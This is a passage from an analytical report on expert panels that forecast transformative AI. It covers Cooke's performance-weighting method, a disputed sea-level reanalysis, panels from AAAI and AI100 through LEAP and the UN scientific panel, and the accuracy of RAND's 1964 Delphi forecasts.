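This measure is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the four bands contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers to ten questions, the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If they contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six of the ten answers are outside the expert's 90 percent ranges, the score is about 0.002.

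An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. The score measures how far the expert's distribution differs from one spread evenly over that range. It is the sum of *f* ln(*f*/*r*) over the bands between percentiles, where *f* is the expert's probability for a band and *r* is the fraction of the range that the band covers. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one whose percentiles are 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2. The expert's information score is the average over all the test questions.

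An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores if her calibration reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. Here is how three imaginary experts would fare with a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 49% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 51% |
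| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but they usually miss the true answer, so her forecasts get zero weight. In practice, analysts often try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the cut-off that produces the weighted combination with the best score on the test questions. They then use those weights to average the experts' full probability distributions.

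The calibration score is too crude for fine distinctions. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges, but one of them also got four middle values exactly right. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the band below the middle value, so her four perfect answers lowered her score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane recommend using the score only to separate good calibration from bad, with 0.05 as a common dividing line. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73 percent scored below 0.05, compared with fewer than 7 percent of combinations of experts.

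### Do the weights work?

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies involving 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic control. It set the performance weights using about 80 percent of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights gave a better combined score in 42 studies. Their calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but their narrower ranges more than made up for it.

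The same team tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts who differed only by luck. If the real experts also differed only by luck, their average calibration should have beaten that of the typical shuffled panel in about half the studies, but it did so in 42 of the 49. Cooke invented the method he was testing, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing, but this is still good evidence that people differ in how well they judge uncertainty.

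The evidence for any particular set of weights is weaker. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated its weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

Part of the method's advantage doesn't depend on weighting some experts more than others. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.58 times as large as with their best weighted combination. It was 1.29 times as large as when they averaged the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and took the median. Averaging percentiles is even worse for describing uncertainty. If one expert's 90 percent range for the arrival of transformative AI is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2080 to 2100,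 averaging the endpoints gives 2054 to 2066, a period in which both experts are nearly sure it won't arrive. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities.

Applying the weights to transformative AI would be hard. Nearly all applications have asked experts to estimate quantities, and the version for yes-or-no events needs many more test questions. The organisers could ask for dates instead, but an expert who gives a 10 percent chance that transformative AI never arrives can't name a year by which its arrival is 95 percent likely.

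Finding suitable test questions is a bigger problem, because the method assumes that experts who do well on them will also do well on the main question. Hanea and Nane consider predictions from the same field the best kind, provided the answers are known soon afterwards, and advise using at least 15. There are many such questions about AI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had tested a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

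Fifteen such questions would show who follows current trends closely, but two researchers could agree on all of them and still disagree completely about whether progress on longer tasks will lead to AI that can do a scientist's whole job. The calibration score also assumes the answers are independent, and in AI they tend to be correlated. If progress speeds up one year, someone who expected slow progress could miss on all 15 questions because of a single mistake. Organisers would do better to publish the test results and keep equal weights, unless a member's ranges are too poor to defend.

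### The same experts, 84 centimetres or 53

The analyst's choices can matter as much as the experts' answers. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked 26 specialists how fast melting ice sheets would be raising the sea level in 2100, and 13 replied with low, middle and high estimates for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. Using Cooke's weights, Bamber and Aspinall estimated in 2013 that the ice sheets would add 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 5 percent chance of more than 84 cm.

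De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed the same answers, reading some of them off published charts by eye. They gave all 13 experts equal weight and got a high-end figure of 53 cm instead of 84 cm, a difference that might lead a coastal engineer to build a very different sea wall. Their middle estimate rose from 29 cm to 35 cm.

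Much of the gap arose because a few experts with very high estimates also received large weights. The two high-end figures also don't mean quite the same thing. Bamber and Aspinall's 84 cm is the top of one combined distribution, which is wider because the experts disagreed. De Vries and van de Wal simulated many possible sets of expert estimates, calculated a high-end figure for each, and reported the median, 53 cm. They show the disagreement separately, as a range of 38 to 77 cm around that median. Their figure is therefore closer to what a typical expert would call the high end. An engineer who treated it as a level with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded would be ignoring the experts who expected more.

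The high-end figure was more sensitive to how the experts' three percentiles were turned into a full distribution than to the weights. Bamber and Aspinall had fitted a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, which needs a minimum value that nobody had asked the experts for. De Vries and van de Wal kept the original weights and chose the minimum that fitted the percentiles exactly, which raised the high-end figure to 117 cm. With another plausible minimum, it fell to 70 cm. The original team, joined by Cooke, replied the next year in a published commentary (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016).

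The study needed these extra assumptions because it reported a total over 90 years, while the experts had answered questions about yearly rates for separate ice sheets. De Vries and van de Wal advise staying as close as possible to what the experts were asked. An analyst who fits curves to a few dates and reads off the chance of transformative AI by 2036 takes the same risk.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

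A wide combined distribution can mean that every expert is unsure, or that each is fairly sure of something different. The law of total variance separates the two. The variance of the combined distribution equals the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means.

LEAP's organisers did this for every question on which members had given a range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the total variance and disagreement between them for 51 percent. For example, the combined distribution for the share of US work hours that AI would assist in 2030 had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 53 percent of the variance coming from uncertainty and 47 percent from disagreement. Those shares correspond to standard deviations of about 16 points for a typical expert's own uncertainty and 15 points for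 the spread between experts.

The split between disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty depends on the type of question. The six researchers' forecasts ranged from 2 to 50 percent, but disagreement accounts for only 18 percent of the variance. A yes-or-no event has a large variance whenever its probability is far from 0 and 100 percent, and that variance counts as each expert's own uncertainty. We therefore can't use LEAP's figures to infer how much AI experts disagree about a single event such as transformative AI by 2036.

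They also depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes, since LEAP typically asked only for the median and the two quartiles. The organisers acknowledge this, and add that a combined distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Averaging the distributions of several well-calibrated people can produce a poorly calibrated one.

The variance among forecasts can also be divided by what the experts disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to say how likely each was. The experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. More evidence about AI capabilities might therefore leave much of that disagreement unresolved.

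### Does anyone need a single number?

Granger Morgan generally prefers to report experts' judgements separately. If half a panel says 2 percent and the other half says 40, the mean of 21 percent matches nobody's view, and a reader could mistake it for a moderate consensus. De Vries and van de Wal criticise the sea-level study on similar grounds. They argue that when experts differ so widely about the high end, "we do not know" is close to the truth, and a single precise figure hides that uncertainty.

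Survey organisers can report both the median forecast and the spread. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and that the middle half of experts ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The median alone would support modest preparation by a government. But a quarter of the experts gave forecasts so low that they would offer almost no reason to prepare, and another quarter thought full automation more likely than not to be feasible by then.

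However, some decisions need one number. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, describe a Dutch ministry that had to decide how far from chemical plants people could build houses. Researchers asked 27 toxicologists, about five for each chemical, what exposure would be fatal, and combined their answers using performance weights. The map could have only one boundary, so if the researchers had delivered five separate curves, an official who knew less toxicology would have had to combine them or pick one. Thompson and colleagues don't think any one method is right in general.

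A funder deciding on AI grants is in much the same position as the ministry, but can first check whether the choice of average matters. Suppose a programme costs $15 million and would be worth $100 million if transformative AI arrived by 2036, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth funding if the probability is above 15 percent. With the six researchers' forecasts, a funder who used the mean would go ahead, but one who used the median or the geometric mean of odds would not. If the programme cost $5 million, all three would lead to the same decision.

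When the choice matters, the mean seems the best default for this kind of decision. Researchers who still disagree after sharing their evidence probably have different pictures of how AI develops, and the funder can't tell whose is right. The median better describes what a typical member thinks. The organisers should name their main rule before they see the answers, so that nobody can choose the rule that gives the most convenient result. They should also publish all six forecasts so that readers can try another rule. Karnofsky only needed to know whether the probability was at least 10 percent. All three averages are at least that high, although two of the six researchers gave a lower figure.

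## What have larger panels concluded about how close transformative AI is?

Karnofsky's 10 percent came out of work with six early-career researchers. Better-known researchers have sat on larger panels about the future of AI, both before and since, but most of those panels used phrases such as "low likelihood" and "plausible" rather than probabilities. Readers therefore have to infer whether the members would have accepted 10 percent.

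### Senior researchers at Asilomar

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scholarly society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. In the terms of reference, AAAI told the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes, including the prospect that computers would reach human-level abilities or surpass human intelligence.

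AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Two others, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, were among the three senior computer scientists Open Philanthropy later consulted for its early work on AI risk. The participants split into three subgroups, which covered the pace and control of AI, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, most members met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

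In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) report that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about large-scale loss of control over AI. They give no date or probability for human-level AI, although timing was part of what the panel was meant to consider. One subgroup suggested that researchers explain to the public "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

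A member could have used that phrase for a 10 percent chance within twenty years or for a one in 10,000 chance within a century. Morgan's science advisers disagreed about as widely over what "likely" meant. The radical outcomes also came mostly from science fiction and from futurists who predicted a "singularity". A researcher can think a robot uprising is far-fetched and still expect computers to do most jobs within thirty years, and the interim report doesn't show how many members held both views.

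Horvitz and Selman contrast their meeting with the one in 1975. The biologists had to respond urgently to a new ability to modify genes, whereas AI scientists openly called their field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". That slow progress helps explain why the panel was calm and why the calm didn't last. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the members saw no great urgency, but that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributes this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

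### Two groups in 2016

The Asilomar meeting inspired a permanent successor at Stanford University, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Every five years a standing committee recruits a new panel to assess the state of the field. Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the first panel, whose 17 members came from universities, company laboratories, and fields such as law and economics. Five of them had taken part in the 2008–09 study.

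The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's panel published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016, four months after Karnofsky's post. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It thought it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with long-term goals of their own, and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was neither coming soon nor probably even possible. It did expect AI to change transport, health care, education and work a good deal by 2030, with self-driving vehicles, for example, soon becoming common.

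In the same year, with the same published research available, a senior panel was reassuring and a junior group saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years. The two groups had different tasks, so their disagreement doesn't show that seniority mattered. The AI100 committee had asked how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, six years before Open Philanthropy's horizon, and had excluded military uses. Nobody asked the senior panel to estimate the probability of an unlikely but enormous change. A member who privately gave transformative AI a 4 percent chance by 2030 and a 10 percent chance by 2036 could have signed the report without contradicting Karnofsky.

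The AI100 panel and Karnofsky seemed to disagree about how general AI methods were. The panel wrote that each application "typically requires years of specialized research and careful, unique construction". If that remained true, AI would advance one task at a time. Karnofsky leaned somewhat towards the view that a few general methods would cover most intellectual functions. The panel's description fitted the products of 2016 well, but to predict 2030 from it, the panel also had to assume that future applications would need as much separate work. Open Philanthropy's group was trying to examine that assumption when it listed the open problems.

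The AI100 members had another reason to sound reassuring. They worried that a fearful public would lead to missteps that slowed AI down or drove it underground, and they contrasted their findings with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. A panel that wants to calm people has little incentive to mention a 10 percent chance of upheaval. Karnofsky had the opposite incentive, because he was explaining why his organisation would spend so much of its senior staff's time on AI.

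### AAAI asks its community

In 2024 AAAI convened another presidential panel, on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then the society's president, chose 24 experienced researchers. They held monthly calls, met for a full day in January 2025 and wrote 17 chapters, one of them on AGI. They also surveyed the wider community for AAAI (2025), and 475 people responded. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students.

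According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would produce AGI. This answer became famous, but the question covered current AI approaches in general. The 76 percent probably isn't a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which chapters' questions to answer. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI chapter drew a similar share, the 76 percent would be between 110 and 200 people, all of whom chose to answer questions on that topic.

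Whatever the exact number, this is good evidence that doubt about scaling is widespread among academic researchers, but much weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. A researcher who thinks scaling alone will never be enough might still expect the missing idea to be found within ten years. She would belong to the 76 percent and have a shorter timeline than most of her colleagues. Karnofsky himself took seriously the possibility that transformative AI needed one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning. AI companies aren't relying on scale alone either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

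Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents thought a substantial change of direction was needed. Most recent progress has come from deep learning, but 62 percent of those who answered the reasoning questions estimated that symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules, would have to make up at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning. The chapter on embodied AI is more hopeful about reaching human-level performance. According to the chapter, there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to embodied agents that perform at human level or better, though it doesn't estimate when anyone might build one.

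The 2025 panel also offers an explanation for the shortage of dates. In the chapter on ethics and safety, its members write that AI went through several "winters" because researchers had promised too much, and that the community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future". Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the speculating. If this is right, senior researchers' silence about timing reflects professional habit as well as their beliefs. A funder who takes the silence to mean a low probability of transformative AI may be attributing to the field a judgement it chose not to make.

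### What governments' panels will sign

Governments began sponsoring the International AI Safety Report after a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. More than 30 people write it, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts but doesn't control them. The second edition came out in February 2026.

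The chapter on capabilities by 2030 gives no probability of its own for AGI. Instead, Bengio and his co-authors present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical precedent:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. In 2030, AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
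- Progress slows, as antibiotic discovery did once chemists had found the easy drugs. AI becomes a useful assistant that can work with a computer but can't robustly learn new skills.
- Progress continues at its recent rate, like the decades-long growth in the power of computer chips. AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month, if they can be done on a computer.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, sets and revises its own plans, and learns on the job.

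AI in the last scenario would probably meet most definitions of AGI that leave out physical work. It is less certain to count as transformative under Karnofsky's detailed definition, because robots in that scenario would still mostly lag behind people.

The OECD judges all four scenarios plausible by 2030, which rules out very little. If "plausible" means a chance of at least 5 percent and the scenarios cover every possibility, the chance of accelerating progress could be anything from 5 to 85 percent. A minister can use the scenarios to check whether her plans would work in each one, but they won't help her decide how much to spend on preparing for any one of them.

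When Bengio and colleagues give numbers about the future, they take them from forecasting studies or extend a trend. For example, they report that AI can complete 30-minute software tasks with 80 percent reliability, and that this length would reach several days by the end of the decade if it kept doubling every seven months. They add that the test tasks lack the complications of real work, such as missing information. They also say experts disagree about whether gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields, whether AI will greatly speed up its own development, and how long businesses will take to adopt it. But they don't report how many experts take each side, so a reader can't tell whether opinion is evenly split or only a few experts dissent.

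The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a broader membership, with 40 members from 37 countries. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its job is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without recommending policies. Its *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026. The members plan thematic briefs before their next annual report, which they are preparing for a UN meeting in May 2027.

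In their executive summary, the members describe progress as rapid and, in some areas, accelerating. If the trend in software tasks continues, they expect AI agents to "soon" complete work that takes programmers days or weeks. They also warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and society's methods for managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The summary gives no probability or date for AGI, which the introduction mentions only as one of the names people have used for AI.

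The UN panel is more precise about disagreements where it has data. On jobs, for example, its members compare a fall of roughly 15 percent in the relative employment of young American workers in AI-exposed occupations with Danish figures that show almost no effect, and suggest that institutions may explain the difference. They couldn't treat AGI in quite the same way, because nobody has data on its arrival, but they could have reported their own beliefs.

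Part of the difficulty is that the text represents a "broad consensus". According to the disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, which leaves room for disagreement. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that in September, less than three months after the report's warning about catastrophe, several members cautioned against frightening people. One of them, the Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, said that "investing in fear" was not that helpful. She may accept the report's warning and object only to the tone of other people's warnings, or she may think catastrophe much less likely than some of her colleagues do. Published probabilities from the members would show which is true.

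Both bodies want to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it is conclusive it may be too late. Probabilities are useful here because they let people act in proportion to a risk they can't yet confirm.

### LEAP and the company leaders

Unlike the official bodies, LEAP asks its members for numerical forecasts. In its first surveys, in 2025, experts expected AI to matter a great deal but doubted that everything would change by 2030. On average, they expected only 23 percent of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario.

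The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, shows more clearly the ordinary future that members expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected data centres of the largest kind to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, about two and a half times the 2024 level. The median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $32 million per employee in 2040, up from $14.2 million. That is healthy growth of between 5 and 6 percent a year, but far from an industrial revolution. In the median forecast, people with up to a year's experience remained near their current low of 7 percent of new hires at big technology companies through 2040.

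Members could have given these medians without ruling out a transformation. Someone who gives it a 30 percent chance by 2040 can still have a conventional median, because the median is the middle of her range and the transformation is in the tail.

Leaders of AI companies tend to talk about this tail as if it were the most likely outcome. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen predicted billion-dollar companies run by two or three people within about two and a half years, Altman thought AI could do it sooner. LEAP asked experts when there would first be three companies that each had at most five full-time employees and were worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5 percent chance by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2032.

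The Forecasting Research Institute compares these forecasts with Altman's remarks as answers to a similar question, but LEAP's condition is much harder to meet. It requires three companies, each worth ten times as much as the ones Altman described. Somebody could agree with him completely and still give LEAP a late date, so the comparison suggests a gap between their views but doesn't show how large it is.

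Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize Problems is also hard to compare with a forecast because his "might" could mean 20 percent or 80. Executives choose which predictions to make in public, and journalists repeat the boldest ones, so even a leader whose private probabilities matched LEAP's could sound far more confident. To measure the gap, the institute would have to ask company leaders its own questions and record their probabilities privately.

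LEAP's industry members didn't differ systematically from the rest of the panel, so the gap may be between executives and nearly everyone else, including some of the executives' own staff. However, few of the industry members worked at the top laboratories.

### What Wave 8 implies

In Wave 8 (April and May 2026), LEAP's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The table combines this probability with the experts' dates, which apply only if such agreement occurs.

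| | If it happens before 2100 | Overall, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Multiplying medians in this way can give a result several percentage points off. Suppose three experts give the event a 60, 80 and 95 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, they give it a 90, 20 and 50 percent chance, respectively, of happening by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall chances by 2050 of 54, 16 and 47.5 percent, so the true median is 47.5 percent. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each member's two answers before taking the median.

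Based on these figures, the experts would put the chance of AGI by 2036, Open Philanthropy's old horizon, at somewhat under 20 percent. This isn't directly comparable with Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI, because LEAP's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, which transformative AI doesn't have to do.

Another question in the same wave is closer to transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members how AI's impact on society by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance to the level of agriculture, a "technology of the millennium", and 11 percent to the level above it, which is for events like the rise of humans. That adds up to a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least as important as agriculture's. This looks like a forecast of transformative AI under the rough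 definition, and it is well above the roughly 20 percent chance that the same panel gave AGI by 2039.

Members may believe, as Karnofsky did, that AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's strict test for AGI. The 35 percent figure is also an average, which a few very confident members can raise, while the AGI figures are medians. Members may also accept a label such as "technology of the millennium" more readily than a list of occupations. Until the institute publishes both answers for each member, nobody can tell which explanation matters most.

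Superforecasters nearly matched the experts on both questions. They also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047, and a 31.5 percent chance of the two highest levels of impact. Their median year was slightly earlier than the experts', a change from the fourth wave, when they tended to expect less progress than experts wherever the groups differed. They had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts over nine months. But 74 percent of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15 percent went up and 11 percent went down by more than a level.

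LEAP asked when AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. At the start of the survey the record was an hour and a half. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached eight hours in about 17 months, in autumn 2027. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts, so the typical expert expected either a marked slowdown or some difficulty that the trend didn't capture.

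### A pilot on AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems took over much of AI research, they might greatly accelerate it, and any date extrapolated from past progress would be too late. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on this possibility with 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters.

The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The organisers measured progress in "effective compute", which accounts for both more computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an older one, and its algorithms need half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The table gives the median probabilities.

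| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

METR points out that AI managing month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. When the organisers asked forecasters to suppose this had happened, the superforecasters' median more than doubled, nearly reaching the experts'. Oddly, the experts' median barely moved. Perhaps they already assumed that AI would manage such projects, or perhaps a median of eight answers is too unstable to interpret. When the organisers instead asked the AI experts to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not.

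The last row of the table shows a larger disagreement. The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving within a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The two groups still disagreed widely when both assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The AI experts generally thought that such a speed-up would mean AGI, and that AGI would cause enormous changes in energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AGI, and they doubted that AGI would change energy use so much, because they expected people to intervene and the building of power stations to take time or hit other physical limits.

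METR calls the results only suggestive. The eight experts weren't a representative sample, and one of them had a doctorate in computer science. Yet the International AI Safety Report repeats the 20 and 8 percent figures, mentioning that they come from a pilot but not that only 18 people took part. A minister could easily assume that the figures came from a large group of experts.

### Why the answers differ

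A researcher could have contributed to a sceptical survey, a neutral scenario exercise, a UN report with a worried tone and a moderate forecast without changing her views. In early 2026, she might give AGI a 15 percent chance by 2036 and a 40 percent chance by 2050, and think current methods won't get there without new ideas. With those views, she could have told AAAI's surveyors that scaling was "unlikely" to be enough, accepted that all four OECD scenarios were plausible, signed the UN panel's summary, and given LEAP forecasts close to its median.

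Much of the apparent conflict between panels therefore comes from differences in the questions organisers asked and the form of answer they required. The definition alone can shift a date by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI in two ways in its article on Wave 8. A footnote requires a system to beat the top human performance, not just the 90th-percentile professional, and sets no cost limit.

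The need for agreement affects the official bodies most. If 40 people's probabilities range from 1 to 60 percent, the only statements they can all sign are vague, and readers may mistake that vagueness for shared uncertainty. Members of a survey panel don't have to agree, so the published results show their differences.

Differences in membership probably explain some of the real disagreement too. METR's experts already forecast AI trends, which people who consider such forecasts pointless are unlikely to do. AAAI's panels consisted of established researchers, many of them from academia, and had several members in common. Between them, Oren Etzioni, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe served on both AAAI panels and the AI100 panel. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI. Panels that share members and read the same research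 can easily make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The date of a panel also matters, but its effect is hard to isolate. The AAAI panel of 2009 was sceptical that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. In 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. Seventeen years of progress presumably explain much of the contrast, though the two panels also had different members and instructions. LEAP provides a cleaner test because it asked the same people the same question about AI's impact nine months apart. The experts' average forecast moved by only a fifth of a level.

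The UN panel could remove much of the ambiguity in its next annual report. Each of its 40 members could privately estimate the probability that AI will meet a stated definition of transformative AI by, say, 2036, and the panel could publish the answers without names. This would fit its mandate to document disagreement, and members would only have to agree that the figures were copied correctly. Some would no doubt refuse to answer, and governments might mistake the median for an official UN forecast. Publishing every answer and the number of refusals would make that mistake less likely.

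## How accurate have expert panels been about AI?

Panels have been making predictions about AI since the 1960s, and many of the dates they gave have passed, although nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI yet. Early panels mostly overestimated AI progress, while recent ones have mostly underestimated it, at least on tests of what AI can do.

### RAND's 1964 study

The Delphi method comes from RAND, a Californian research institute that worked largely on military questions. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe using it to question six panels, one of them on automation. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, half were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. Members forecast the date by which they thought an event was as likely as not to have happened.

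The table compares some of the automation panel's median dates with what happened. Several dates are ranges because Gordon and Helmer plotted most medians on a chart and printed only a few as numbers. The ranges come from each event's position in their list, which is ordered by date.

| Event | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computers look up legal information | 1974–1979 | Lawyers began using commercial search systems in the 1970s |
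| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Online translators spread in the 2000s, and their grammar became fairly reliable from about 2016 |
| Widespread robot services, including housework | 1979–1990 | Still rare in 2026, apart from simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Chatbots that could read a question and its diagram became widely available in 2023 |
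| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis began serving the public in a few cities around 2020 |

The panel was right about legal searches, but its translation forecast was roughly four decades early and soon looked doubtful. In a 2016 history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 advisory report which found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine and that nobody would soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for the field.

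The IQ forecast shows how a Delphi exercise can lead people to agree on the wrong answer. In the third questionnaire, a quarter of the answers were 2025 or later. Gordon and Helmer then clarified that the machine only had to answer printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams. In the last round, three-quarters of the answers were 2000 or earlier. The people who would have been closest to right had changed their answers or dropped out. The spread had narrowed a great deal, but Gordon and Helmer couldn't tell how much of this came from the clearer wording. Members also gave dates by which they were 90 percent confident a forecast would come true, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away as their even-odds dates. For the IQ machine, that ratio would give a date of about 2011, still more than a decade too early.

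Gordon has since judged the study more favorably. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) lists 13 of the study's forecasts as "on target", including automatic translation, and five big misses, such as fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. But it counts a forecast as on target if the event happened, regardless of when. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective for RAND, does the same and also credits the study with predicting automatic translators. This standard is generous, because a company that spent the 1970s preparing for machine translation would have been far too early.

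Some of the forecasts can't be scored. The panel expected "widespread use of automatic decision making" in management by 1979, and readers could disagree about whether this happened decades ago or still hasn't happened. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that some asked for a single date for something that develops gradually.

The panel on population expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below what a simple extrapolation of past growth implied. The actual figure was just over 6 billion. Members expected growth to slow, mostly because of birth control, but their forecast would have been more accurate if they had stayed closer to the trend.

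### Was early optimism typical?

Other forecasts from the period did badly too. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi exercise to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Coefficient Giving published an evaluation of 100 technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45 percent came true, though Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them. Neither set of forecasts was mainly about AI.

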